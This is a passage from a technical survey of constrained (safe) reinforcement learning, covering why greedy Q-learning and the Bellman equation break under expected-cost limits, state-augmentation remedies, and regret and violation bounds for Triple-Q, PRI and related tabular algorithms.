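Some of these excesses are too small to mean much, such as PPO-Lagrangian's average of 25.8 on one navigation task, with a standard deviation of 35. Others are large, such as CUP's average of 174 on a task where a car has to press buttons. CPO was the most consistent, exceeding the limit on every navigation task and meeting it on every speed task. This may be because navigation costs depend heavily on where the hazards happen to be, which makes both the cost and the advantages harder to estimate.

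Whether an algorithm keeps to a cost limit also depends on its implementation, so a user can't predict this from the algorithm's name alone, even if a theorem supports the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues, testing FOCOPS against CPO on a simulated ant with a limit of about 103, measured an average cost of 100 for CPO. Yang and colleagues measured 121 for CPO on the same task with almost the same limit.

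### What off-policy methods can borrow

An off-policy method can also set λ from measured episodes, as Girstl and colleagues do, and can apply the PID rule to the same measurements.

Averaging the cost over several episodes makes the estimate lag behind the current policy. SAC commonly updates its networks about once per environment step, so the policy may change 20,000 times while the robot completes 20 episodes. The average then covers many policies, most of them out of date. Using only the latest episode reduces the lag but, in the earlier example, raises the standard error from 4.5 to 20. The algorithm could also hold the policy fixed for 20 episodes and then make many updates from the buffer. The average would then measure a single policy, but it would be the policy from before those updates.

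CPO's bound is harder to use with off-policy data because it depends on states from the current policy and on the new policy staying close to it, while a replay buffer contains states from many older policies. Zhang and colleagues left the use of off-policy data in FOCOPS to future work.

Even a perfectly measured λ would solve only part of the problem, because it sets the weight on cost and the actor still has to learn which actions are costly. In PPO-Lagrangian, the actor learns this largely from the costs that followed the current policy's own actions. In SAC or TD3, the policy gradient passes through the cost critic, so the actor relies on the critic's predictions even for actions the agent has never tried. If the critic predicts zero cost for a hazard, raising λ does not help, because λ times zero is still zero. The measured cost then stays above the limit and λ keeps rising, so the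 robot gives up reward to avoid the hazards its critic predicts while still driving through the one it misses.

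## Why greedy action choice and the Bellman equation fail under a cost limit

Value-based Q-learning would have trouble with a cost limit even if its cost estimates were perfect. In ordinary RL problems, some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state, and the best action in that state doesn't depend on where the episode began. Q-learning relies on both of these facts, and a limit on expected cost can make both false.

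### One state, two actions

Suppose each episode consists of one decision. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward and cost of 0, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.4. Always playing A breaks the limit, and always playing B earns no reward. If an agent plays A with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost both equal p, so the best policy plays A 40% of the time.

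A greedy agent scores each action by its reward minus λ times its cost, which is 1 − λ for A and 0 for B. It plays only A when λ is below 1 and only B when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the actions tie, and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties or on tiny errors in the Q-values. No value of λ makes the agent play A 40% of the time.

Adjusting λ during training doesn't solve this. With a step size η of 0.1, an episode with A raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06, and an episode with B lowers it by 0.04. Starting from λ = 0.97, the agent plays A, B, A, B, B, and λ returns to 0.97. Over this cycle the agent plays A two times in five, which is the correct fraction, but whenever training stops, the final policy plays only A or only B. λ keeps oscillating even though each update is immediate and uses the exact cost. A PID rule could not stop this, because a greedy agent's cost is always 0 or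 1 and so never equals the limit of 0.4.

The same structure appears in practical problems. In *Fast Adaptation of Activity Sensing Policies in Mobile Devices*, Abu Alsheikh, Niyato and colleagues (2016) studied when a phone should sleep and when it should track its user's activity, under a limit on mobile data. At a fixed λ, the best policy wakes the phone only when its battery is above some threshold. They prove that under the data limit, the best policy is a random mixture of two such policies.

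### How many states need randomising

With one cost limit, some best policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions, provided that the numbers of states and actions are finite, the starting state is fixed, and reward and cost have the same discount factor. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) credits this result to Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz. With several limits, some best policy has at most as many randomised choices as there are limits. This theorem is from Eitan Altman's textbook on CMDPs, and *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies it to assigning patients to treatments.

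A counting argument explains the result. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so finding the best policy is a linear program. For each of the |S| states, the program has one equation that matches visits to that state with the ways of getting there. The cost limit adds one more constraint, for a total of |S| + 1. A solvable linear program of this kind has a best solution with no more non-zero values than constraints. Leaving aside states the agent never visits, each state needs at least one non-zero value, so at most one is left for a second action in some state. Without a cost limit, none is left over, so ordinary problems never require randomness. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a similar count for the problem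 of maximizing the average of the worst outcomes.

If cost and reward have different discount factors, the best policy may have to randomise and change over time for the first n steps before it becomes fixed and deterministic.

An agent that can't randomise may lose a little reward or a lot. The two actions in the randomised state define two deterministic policies that are identical everywhere else, and the one with the lower cost meets the limit. The loss is therefore small if the agent rarely visits that state or if little depends on the choice there. It is large if the state is a junction where the robot chooses between a shortcut through the hazards and a long way round. In the two-action problem, the best deterministic policy chooses B and earns 0 instead of 0.4. Some designers want a deterministic policy anyway, perhaps because it is easier to check. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained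 Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that efficiently computes a policy close to the best deterministic one.

Greedy Q-learning also fails when we allow more complicated deterministic policies. Suppose the agent has a useless sensor that shows a random number between 0 and 1 before each decision. Playing A whenever the number is below 0.4 is now a deterministic policy, and it is optimal. Q-learning on r − λc can't find it, because the number affects neither reward nor cost. The true Q-values are the same for every reading, so the agent still plays only A, only B or whatever its tie-breaking produces.

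### Haviv's example

Q-learning's target comes from the Bellman equation, which for an ordinary problem is:

V*(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ E[ V*(s′) ] }

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. The Bellman equation can break a long problem into single steps because the best way to continue from the next state, s′, does not depend on how the agent got there. A policy that is optimal from the start is therefore also optimal from every state it reaches.

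In 1996 Moshe Haviv published a small constrained problem in which Bellman's principle fails. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces the problem and replies to it. The process starts in state x and moves with equal probability to chain 1 or state y. A chain is a group of states that the process never leaves once it enters. The agent makes its only decision in state y, where action a leads to chain 2 and action b leads to chain 3. Chain 1 pays nothing, chain 2 pays $10 per step, and chain 3 pays $20 per step. Each chain includes some bad states, and the expected long-run frequency of visits to them must not exceed 0.125. This frequency is 0.2 in chain 1, 0.1 in chain 3, and low enough in chain 2 for action a to meet the limit.

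If the agent starts in x, choosing b in y leads to bad states with a frequency of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. This is over the limit, so an agent that doesn't randomise has to choose a. If the agent starts in y, it can choose b, because chain 3's frequency of 0.1 is within the limit and the reward is higher. The actions available in y and everything that can happen afterwards are the same in both cases. The best action differs only because the frequency from x includes chain 1, which the agent can no longer enter once it is in y. A Q-table has only one entry for taking b in y, so it can't rank the actions correctly for both starting points.

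Chong and colleagues reply that a form of Bellman's principle survives if the limit changes along the way. Chain 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the overall frequency, which leaves 0.025 for the half of cases that pass through y. The frequency from y onwards can therefore be at most 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, and under this limit a is the right choice in y as well. More generally, they prove that a policy satisfying a set of Lagrangian optimality conditions remains optimal at every state it can reach, but for a problem with an adjusted limit.

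They doubted that this would satisfy Haviv, and they give an example that supports him. A person wins the lottery with a small probability ε and then decides whether to squander the money. Someone who doesn't win decides whether to buy a yacht. The average frequency of being broke must not exceed 0.3, and a non-winner who skips the yacht is broke with frequency 0.2. With ε = 0.01, the residual limit for winners is 0.3 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.2, because winners are too rare to change the average much. A frequency can't exceed 1, so the limit doesn't constrain winners, and they should squander everything.

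Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold in every possible run. This stops lottery winners from squandering their money, but no policy is then acceptable in his original problem, because chain 1 alone exceeds 0.125. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect, which here means chains 2 and 3. The agent can then choose b in y from either starting point. This seems sensible for the example, but it gives up the overall limit of 0.125, which may be the figure a regulator cares about.

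If the starting state and the cost limit are fixed, some best policy depends only on the current state, provided that it may randomise, so Haviv's example does not show that an agent needs to remember its history. Roy and colleagues cite Altman for the existence of such a policy, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) extends the result to continuous states under conditions such as closed and bounded action sets and transition probabilities that vary continuously. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, were less sure that such policies suffice, because they saw no clear equivalent of the Bellman equation for constrained problems. By Altman's theorem, they do suffice when the limit is on expected cost. The limit does, however, remove the step-by-step recursion that Q-learning uses to find the best policy.

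### What a fixed λ repairs

If λ is fixed, the Bellman equation holds again, because maximizing the reward r − λc is an ordinary problem without a cost limit. Some best policy is then deterministic, and tabular Q-learning converges under its usual conditions. In Haviv's problem, the best action in y at any given λ is the same whether the agent starts in x or in y. However, the right λ depends on the starting state. It is 0 from y, but from x it has to be high enough to make a better than b.

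We still have to find the right λ, and here the theory looks encouraging. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the Lagrangian approach reaches exactly the best reward possible under the cost limit, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within the limit.

The proof uses the curve of best achievable reward against cost limit. Suppose one policy earns 10 at a cost of 20, and another earns 16 at a cost of 40. Averaging their discounted visit counts x(s, a) gives the visit counts of a third policy, which earns 13 at a cost of 30. The curve therefore never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. For a curve of this shape, the duality gap is zero by a standard result in optimisation.

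We can check this in the two-action problem, where the best value of the Lagrangian at a given λ is max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.4λ. This is 1 at λ = 0, 0.7 at λ = 0.5, 0.4 at λ = 1 and 0.8 at λ = 2. The minimum, 0.4, equals the reward of the best constrained policy. But at λ = 1, A and B also score 0.4. A gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.6 for exceeding the limit, and B gets a reward of 0 plus a credit of 0.4 for staying below it. Even at the right λ, Q-learning can therefore return a policy that breaks the limit or one that earns no reward, because the mixture scores no higher than either.

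Two years later, the same four researchers reached this conclusion in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They prove that every optimal constrained policy maximises the Lagrangian at the right λ, but that other policies may maximise it too. In their example, an agent monitors two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves in every state is optimal. If the constraints are replaced by a reward for time in each region, set by λ, the agent either shuttles to and from the base, stays in one region for ever, or does equally well under every policy.

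Such ties must occur at the right λ whenever every best constrained policy randomises, because an ordinary problem always has a deterministic best policy. In a finite problem, the curve of reward against limit consists of straight segments with deterministic policies, including greedy ones, at the corners. An arbitrary limit usually falls along a segment rather than at a corner. Every point on a segment has the same slope and therefore the same λ. The policies along it tie, and the agent can't use λ to choose the one that meets the limit.

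Girstl and colleagues overlook this step. They infer from the zero duality gap that the Lagrangian approach will converge to the optimal policy, given unlimited data. But apart from occasional random moves, their SafeDSR chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ(K(s, a) − b), where K is the predicted future cost and b is the budget. Since b is the same for every action, it doesn't affect the choice, and the agent is greedy on reward minus λ times cost, as in the two-action problem. The theorem therefore guarantees the value of the best policy but not that the agent will find that policy. The algorithm may still do well in a maze where some deterministic route comes close to the limit.

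Paternain and colleagues also extend their result to neural networks, with only a small loss. The extension requires a network that can approximate any policy, including those that choose actions at random. A network that always picks the action with the highest Q-value cannot approximate these random policies. The paper measures the difference between two policies in a state by summing the differences in their action probabilities. Always playing B differs from the 40/60 mixture by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, however large the network is.

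### Averaging policies over time

The two-action agent already behaves correctly over a whole training cycle, so one repair is to use all of its policies instead of only the last. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent always follows a best policy for the current λ and keeps updating λ from the observed results, its long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the best by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far a step's cost can be from the limit. In the two-action problem B is 0.6, so with η = 0.1 the shortfall is at most 0.018. Triple-Q, a tabular algorithm with proven guarantees, also relies on totals over many episodes.

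To keep this behaviour after training, a designer can save the policies along the way and draw one at random for each episode. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves, for continuous-time problems, that a mixture of N + 1 stationary policies is enough for N limits, so two are enough for a single limit. But the designer still has to find the right two and their weights. Saving every network from a long run is impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters doesn't work, because the resulting network does not generally behave like a mixture of the originals.

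Users may also find a randomized policy hard to accept. A delivery robot that cuts through a crowd in 40% of its episodes and waits in the other 60% may meet its cost limit on average, but people in the crowd will notice only the episodes in which it cuts through.

The agent could instead keep adjusting λ during deployment. This is slow if it has to relearn its policy each time λ crosses a critical value. In the monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method for 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each. The λ for one region passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched to that region only after about 390,000. In between, the region's λ kept rising and the agent kept neglecting it. A Q-network trained on r − λc has the same problem, because its Q-values depend on λ, which keeps changing.

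### Adding λ to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues remove this delay by giving the policy λ as an extra input. During training, they sample many combinations of state and λ, and the agent learns the best action for each. Every value of λ defines an ordinary RL problem, so any RL algorithm can learn these actions, including Q-learning. After training, the agent keeps updating λ from its results and switches behaviour as soon as λ crosses a critical value. λ therefore records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement.

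The method was tested on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. The agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. It had no other reward to pursue, so the test shows only that the method can satisfy limits, not how much reward it gives up to do so. Training took a million iterations, even though the agent's state is just a position on a plane, because the policy has to work for every λ it may later encounter. The guarantee applies to long-run averages, so it offers little assurance for a robot that runs for only a few episodes.

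### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A more direct repair, suggested by the reply to Haviv, is for the agent to keep track of the limit as it changes. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) uses a Bellman equation whose state includes the remaining limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a limit to every possible next state. The cost of the step plus the expected value of the new limits, or a more cautious measure of them, must not exceed the current limit. In Haviv's problem, an agent in x with a limit of 0.125 would assign 0.2 to chain 1 and 0.05 to y, which average to 0.125. The agent needs the transition probabilities to check this average, and Q-learning doesn't have them.

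*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a learning algorithm. It builds on the budgeted MDP, which Craig Boutilier and Tyler Lu introduced in 2016 so that a user could change the cost limit without retraining. Given the state and a budget β, the policy outputs an action and the budget for the next step. The Q-function predicts reward and cost separately.

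This changes what "greedy" means. Instead of taking the action with the highest Q-value, the agent looks for the mixture of actions with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is at most β. It plots each option by predicted cost and reward, keeps the upper edge of the plot's convex hull, and finds the two neighbouring options whose costs, q₁ and q₂, lie on either side of β. It then takes the more expensive option with probability

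p = (β − q₁) / (q₂ − q₁)

For the two-action problem this gives (0.4 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.4, the right answer.

Each ordinary Bellman update shrinks the distance between any two Q-functions by a factor of γ, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. Carrara and colleagues prove that their update lacks this property whenever there are at least two actions, so it loses this guarantee of convergence. Suppose, for example, that two options have predicted costs of 0.39 and 0.41 and rewards of 0 and 1, and the budget β is 0.4. The agent then chooses each option half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. If both cost predictions drop by 0.01, the second option fits the budget and the expected reward rises to 1, so an error of 0.01 in predicted cost becomes an error of 0.5 in expected reward.

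Their algorithm nevertheless converged in experiments on spoken dialogue and simulated driving. They conjecture that the update converges when predicted reward doesn't rise too steeply with predicted cost. But this requires a slope below 1/γ − 1, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99, and many problems will have steeper trade-offs. The update also needs more computation. With four actions and 100 possible budgets, the agent sorts 400 options for every stored transition, whereas DQN only picks the largest of four numbers. Carrara and colleagues call this step the main bottleneck and spread it over many processors.

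Sootla and colleagues avoid the complicated update by changing the constraint. Their agent starts with a budget z = d, and each step changes it to

z′ = (z − c) / γ

where dividing by γ accounts for discounting. While z is at least 0, the agent receives its normal reward, and once z is negative it receives a large penalty at every step. The result is an ordinary problem with one extra state variable. The Bellman equation holds for any finite penalty, and as the penalty grows, the optimal values approach those of a problem in which the agent may never exceed its budget. Because the change affects only the environment, any RL algorithm can use it, and Sootla and colleagues tried it with SAC as well as with PPO and TRPO.

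The limit now applies to every episode instead of the average, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one. In the two-action problem, a single A exceeds the budget of 0.4, so the agent always plays B and earns nothing. Longer episodes reduce the loss. If the agent makes ten undiscounted decisions with a total budget of 4, it can play A four times and then B six times, earning 4, as much as the best random policy, without randomising. Many users would prefer this stricter limit anyway, but the results are not directly comparable with those of methods that limit expected cost.

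*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) takes a similar approach but tracks the cost so far instead of the budget left. It adapts both DQN and SAC this way, so state augmentation is a practical way to use value-based methods for safe RL.

The extra variable mostly adds computation. For the robot with a limit of 25 hazard steps per episode, an undiscounted budget has 26 possible values from 0 to 25, plus one for exceeding the limit, so a table needs 27 times as many entries. A network needs only one more input, although it has to learn how behaviour should change with the budget. The agent doesn't need 27 times as much data, because it can calculate the next budget from the cost of the step. An off-policy method could also reuse a stored transition with budgets the robot didn't have at the time.

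Methods designed to come with a proof can still require an extreme amount of computation. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study an agent that learns while running continuously for T steps in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. They give the agent a running total of its violations and use this total to set the penalty for further violations. The penalty is zero while the agent is within its limit, then rises in proportion to the total up to a fixed maximum. Because the penalty depends on the state, the reward function never changes during training, which removes the main difficulty in analysing a changing λ. They prove that lost reward and total violation both grow only in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

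To do this, they divide the range of possible totals, from −2T to 2T, into steps of 1/√T. This makes about four million values for each original state when T = 10,000, and about four billion when T = 1,000,000. The computation grows with S²A·T^2.5, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The method also learns the transition probabilities and plans with them, so it is not Q-learning in either sense. It shows that adding to the state can give strong guarantees while keeping the limit on average cost, but it requires too much computation for large problems.

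### Which methods this obstacle affects

A policy network that outputs probabilities can represent the mixture directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, 2015), an introduction to the field, presents Q-learning for problems without a cost limit and policy gradient methods for problems with or without one. In one policy form it describes, the agent has an adjustable score for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The agent plays A 40% of the time when A's score is about 0.41 lower than B's.

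The agent must also find this policy, but at λ = 1 the two-action Lagrangian doesn't favor any policy over another. SAC's bonus for spreading out its actions helps by making the probability of playing A fall smoothly as λ rises, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. If the bonus has weight τ, the best policy for a given λ has a score difference of (1 − λ)/τ. With τ = 0.2, the agent plays A 40% of the time at λ ≈ 1.08, and λ can settle there. In larger problems, the bonus also reduces reward somewhat, because it encourages randomness in every state when only one state needs it.

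A value-based learner could do the same by choosing actions with probabilities that increase with their Q-values. It would no longer be greedy, but it would need no separate actor. The obstacle is therefore a reason to modify DQN before using it under a cost limit, but it doesn't rule out learning from Q-values. This obstacle and the continuous actions of the standard benchmarks help explain why value-based methods are so rare in safe RL.

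The weakness of greedy action choice explains much less about off-policy actor-critics. DDPG and TD3 partly share it because their actors output a single action for each state. With continuous controls, that action can often be a compromise, such as a moderate speed, but there may be no useful compromise between driving through a hazard and driving around it. SAC doesn't have this restriction because its actor can represent the same kinds of mixture as PPO's.

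## Tabular Q-learning algorithms with proven guarantees

A greedy agent cannot mix two actions within one policy, but it can play action A in 40% of its episodes and action B in the rest. Researchers have used this idea to build constrained Q-learning algorithms with proven performance guarantees for problems small enough to store every Q-value in a table. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) introduced the main example, Triple-Q. Triple-Q is model-free, meaning it learns values directly without estimating transition probabilities.

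### How Triple-Q works

The problem has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and the agent trains for K episodes, with K fixed in advance. Triple-Q turns the cost limit into a minimum, ρ, on total "utility", where each step's utility is 1 minus its cost. A limit of 25 hazard steps in 1,000 becomes ρ = 975.

The algorithm keeps a Q-table for reward, a second table, U, for utility, and a single number, Z, that records how far the agent has fallen short of ρ. Wei and colleagues call Z a virtual queue, because the shortfall builds up like a backlog of jobs. In state s at step h, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

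Q_h(s, a) + (Z / K^0.2) U_h(s, a)

so Z / K^0.2 plays the role of λ. Once the agent has chosen its next action, a′, it updates the reward table:

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_h(s, a) + α [ r + Q_{h+1}(s′, a′) + b ]

The utility table follows the same rule, with utility in place of r. As in Sarsa, the target uses the value of the chosen action a′ instead of the maximum value, because the agent may avoid the action with the highest reward value if its utility is low. But a′ has the highest combined value, so the combined value still follows the Q-learning rule while Z is fixed.

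The bonus b is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried, which encourages exploration. In the utility table, this optimism makes predicted cost too low. Triple-Q compensates with a safety margin, m, when it updates the queue:

Z ← max(0, Z + ρ + m − Ū)

Here Ū is the utility that the U table predicts at the start of each episode, averaged over a block of episodes called a frame. Triple-Q therefore sets λ from predictions, as SAC-Lag does, rather than from measured costs.

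A frame lasts K^0.6 episodes. With K = 100,000, training has 100 frames of 1,000 episodes, and Z / K^0.2 rises by 0.1 for each unit of shortfall. Z starts at zero, so the agent ignores the constraint throughout the first 1,000 episodes.

The tables and the queue need different time scales because the tables depend on λ. If Z changed after every episode, the tables would have no time to adapt, and learning could diverge. If Z changed too rarely, the agent would spend too long with a wrong value of λ. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method whose learning targets don't contain λ, so its Q-functions converge however λ changes, and only the policy needs λ to change slowly. This argument does not apply to Triple-Q, because its targets depend on λ through a′.

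### The bounds in numbers

Regret is the total reward an agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy within the limit. Let ζ be the slack, the amount by which some policy can stay below the cost limit, and let ι be a factor that grows with the logarithm of K. Apart from a negligible term, Wei and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ (13/ζ) H⁴ √(S A ι³) K^0.8

The bound on average loss per episode shrinks as K^−0.2, so halving it takes 32 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many if regret were proportional to √K.

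The bound holds, and the total violation is zero, once

K ≥ ( 16 √(S A H⁶ ι³) / ζ )⁵

provided that K is also at least e^(1/ζ). Take S·A = 100 and H = 10, and set ζ and ι to 1. The threshold is then 160,000⁵, or about 10²⁶ episodes. A simulator running a million episodes per second would need about three trillion years. Setting ι to 1 is generous, too. With the value in the theorem, the threshold is about 10⁵⁸.

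The threshold is so high because the proof requires the safety margin, m = 8 √(S A H⁶ ι³) / K^0.2, to be at most half the slack. In this example, the margin is 8,000 when K = 100,000, although an episode's total utility cannot exceed 10. Even after 10²⁶ episodes, the regret bound allows an average loss of about 8 out of a possible 10 per episode.

These figures are sufficient conditions for the hardest problems of a given size, and the proof combines several loose estimates, so Triple-Q may stay within its limit in shorter runs. But the theorem does not guarantee this for any run of realistic length. The threshold also rises steeply with the horizon. Doubling the horizon multiplies the threshold by about 33,000.

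Triple-Q looks far better in practice. In a grid world where the agent was allowed to hit obstacles at most six times per episode, it learned a good policy within that limit in about 20,000 episodes. Wei and colleagues presumably used a much smaller margin than the theorem prescribes. They also built a version, not covered by the proofs, that uses neural networks, a replay buffer and a separate actor. On a navigation task, this version learned a safe policy with high reward in about 0.45 million steps, compared with 4.5 million for Worst-Case SAC.

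### What "zero violation" counts

Triple-Q's violation is a signed total, so safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Suppose the robot spends 65 steps in hazards in each of its first 100 episodes and 5 steps in each of the next 200. It exceeds the limit of 25 by a total of 4,000 steps in the first 100 episodes and stays below it by a total of 4,000 in the next 200, so the violation is zero. The theorem's high-probability version uses the same total.

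Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, argue that such offsetting hides prolonged unsafe behaviour. In automated anaesthesia, for example, a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. The paper instead uses strong violation, which adds up only the excesses and would be 4,000 for this robot. Strong violation still uses each policy's expected cost, not the cost of individual episodes.

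An algorithm that follows one greedy policy per episode has to rely on offsetting. In the two-action problem, an episode with A exceeds the limit of 0.4 by 0.6. An agent that plays A in 40% of its episodes adds an average of 0.24 per episode to its strong violation for as long as it runs. It can lower this average only by playing A less often, which reduces its reward.

The guarantee for the final policy also depends on averaging, because it covers only a random mixture of all K training policies. As a less demanding substitute, Wei and colleagues froze the two tables and let the queue keep changing, which worked about as well in the grid world.

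### Two other model-free algorithms

A year before Triple-Q, *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Bai, Aggarwal and Gattami, 2020) proposed a Q-learning method that does randomise, but only over the first action of an episode. It chooses the probabilities that do best against the least favourable λ, with a term that keeps λ bounded. From the second step on, the agent acts greedily with respect to that λ.

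Over T total steps, their regret bound grows as T^(1/2+u) and their violation bound as T^(1−u/2), where the user picks u between 0 and 1/2. Both grow as T^(5/6) when u is 1/3. Bai and colleagues count only the episodes that exceed the limit, which is a stricter measure than Triple-Q's total.

However, these bounds cannot hold for every problem. One counterexample adds a step before the two-action problem in which the agent's choice makes no difference. Randomising in that step has no effect, and in the second step the agent plays either A or B without randomising. The violation can grow more slowly than T only if the agent plays A ever more rarely, which loses it nearly 0.4 in reward per episode. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition. The method did work in a simulated queue of customers, where average costs settled around their limits by about episode 3,000 and the reward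 came close to the optimum.

Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, exploit the fact that one limit requires at most one randomised decision. Their algorithm, PRI, works in three phases:

1. Pruning runs Triple-Q repeatedly with and without a given action, and removes the action if the agent can do equally well without it. With one limit, at most two greedy policies remain.
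2. Refinement runs these policies, measures their reward and utility, and finds the best weights for mixing them.
3. Identification counts how often the mixture takes each action in each state, and uses the counts to build a single randomised policy.

PRI's regret grows only as H√K, up to logarithmic factors, with zero total violation. A modified version keeps violation to the same √K rate even when safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. Both results require a "well-separated" problem, in which losing a necessary action always does a fixed amount of harm. They also require a large K, but the theorem does not specify how large.

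In a test of 8 million episodes, Triple-Q lost 1.57 million in reward and PRI lost about 69,000. Both met the limit in total, and Triple-Q did so with far fewer than 10²⁶ episodes. PRI's final policy earned 1.561 per episode, against an optimum of 1.573. But pruning took far more data than the theory calls for. With K at 5 million, each run of Triple-Q should last about 47 episodes under the theory, but Zhou and colleagues used 200,000 episodes for each comparison phase in a grid world.

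### How many episodes a model-based method needs

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that a model-based algorithm can find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best, and which exceeds the limit by at most ε, after about S A H³/ε² episodes. This matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. If the final policy may not exceed the limit, the algorithm needs about S A H⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes.

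In the earlier example, with ε = 0.1 and all constants and logarithms set to 1, this gives 10⁷ episodes if small violations are acceptable and 10⁹ if they are not. Triple-Q's bound, simplified in the same way, gives 10³⁰ for the same accuracy in reward. But the model-based algorithm needs a lot of computation, because it prescribes about 10⁸ rounds of planning before each episode. It also outputs a mixture of many policies, and its measure of violation during training lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

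*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) had already combined √K regret with zero violation in a model-based method, but the user has to supply a safe policy and its cost at the start.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Recent work tries to provide guarantees for the agent's final policy, which is usually the one people deploy. Zuo and colleagues' FlexDOME starts with a wide safety margin and narrows it as the agent learns, while an entropy bonus and a penalty on large λ damp the oscillations. Its strong violation stays nearly constant as the number of episodes T grows, while its regret grows as T^(5/6). However, FlexDOME is not Q-learning, because it estimates a transition model and its policies are stochastic.

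Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) do without a transition model in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. They use similar damping, and their proof covers off-policy data because the agent keeps its earlier episodes and adds a new one after each update. In comparable tabular problems, they reduce the required number of episodes from a multiple of ε⁻¹⁴ to a multiple of ε⁻⁶. At ε = 0.1, that factor falls from 10¹⁴ to 10⁶. The method has a separate actor, so the result is stronger evidence for off-policy actor-critics than for greedy Q-learning.

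*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) proves that a constrained Q-learning method converges, but the method's safety value tracks the worst moment of a run instead of a total over the run. The update for that value shrinks errors at every step, as the ordinary Bellman update does.

| Algorithm | Learns a model | Growth of lost reward | Growth of violation | Safe episodes offset unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
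| Bai and colleagues, with u = 1/3 | No | T^(5/6) | T^(5/6) | No |
| Triple-Q | No | K^(4/5) | Zero for very large K | Yes |
| PRI, well-separated problems | No | √K | Zero for large K | Yes |
| Liu, Li and Yang, small violations allowed | Yes | √K | √K | Yes |
| FlexDOME | Yes | T^(5/6) | Nearly constant | No |

### Constraints, missing models or proofs

Triple-Q's slow rate appears when a method has to handle constraints without a model. The model-based result with constraints matches the unconstrained one, and Liu, Li and Yang cite model-free Q-learning with near-optimal regret in problems without constraints. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) reports the same pattern for agents that run continuously. The error shrinks as T^(−1/2) for constrained model-based methods and for unconstrained model-free ones, but only as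 T^(−1/6) for a constrained model-free method.

Much of this gap probably comes from the proofs. Standard arguments for unconstrained problems rely on Bellman's principle, which can fail under a cost limit. In Triple-Q, only the combined value is guaranteed to be optimistic, not the reward value alone, so the proof has to bound the difference through the queue. Loose bounds are also common without constraints. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives the first regret bound for classical Q-learning without exploration bonuses in discounted problems, and the bound grows at nearly N^(9/10) over N steps.

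But tabular Triple-Q also needs new episodes when λ changes, because it uses each transition only once. A model-based agent can plan again from the data it already has, and a Q-learner with a replay buffer could reuse old transitions at the new λ. In the example with H = 10 and ι = 1, the bonus Triple-Q adds at the start of each frame resets both tables to their maximum unless K exceeds about 3 × 10¹¹. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model-free algorithm can beat K^(4/5), and PRI resolves this only for well-separated problems.

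## Deep Q-networks with cost constraints

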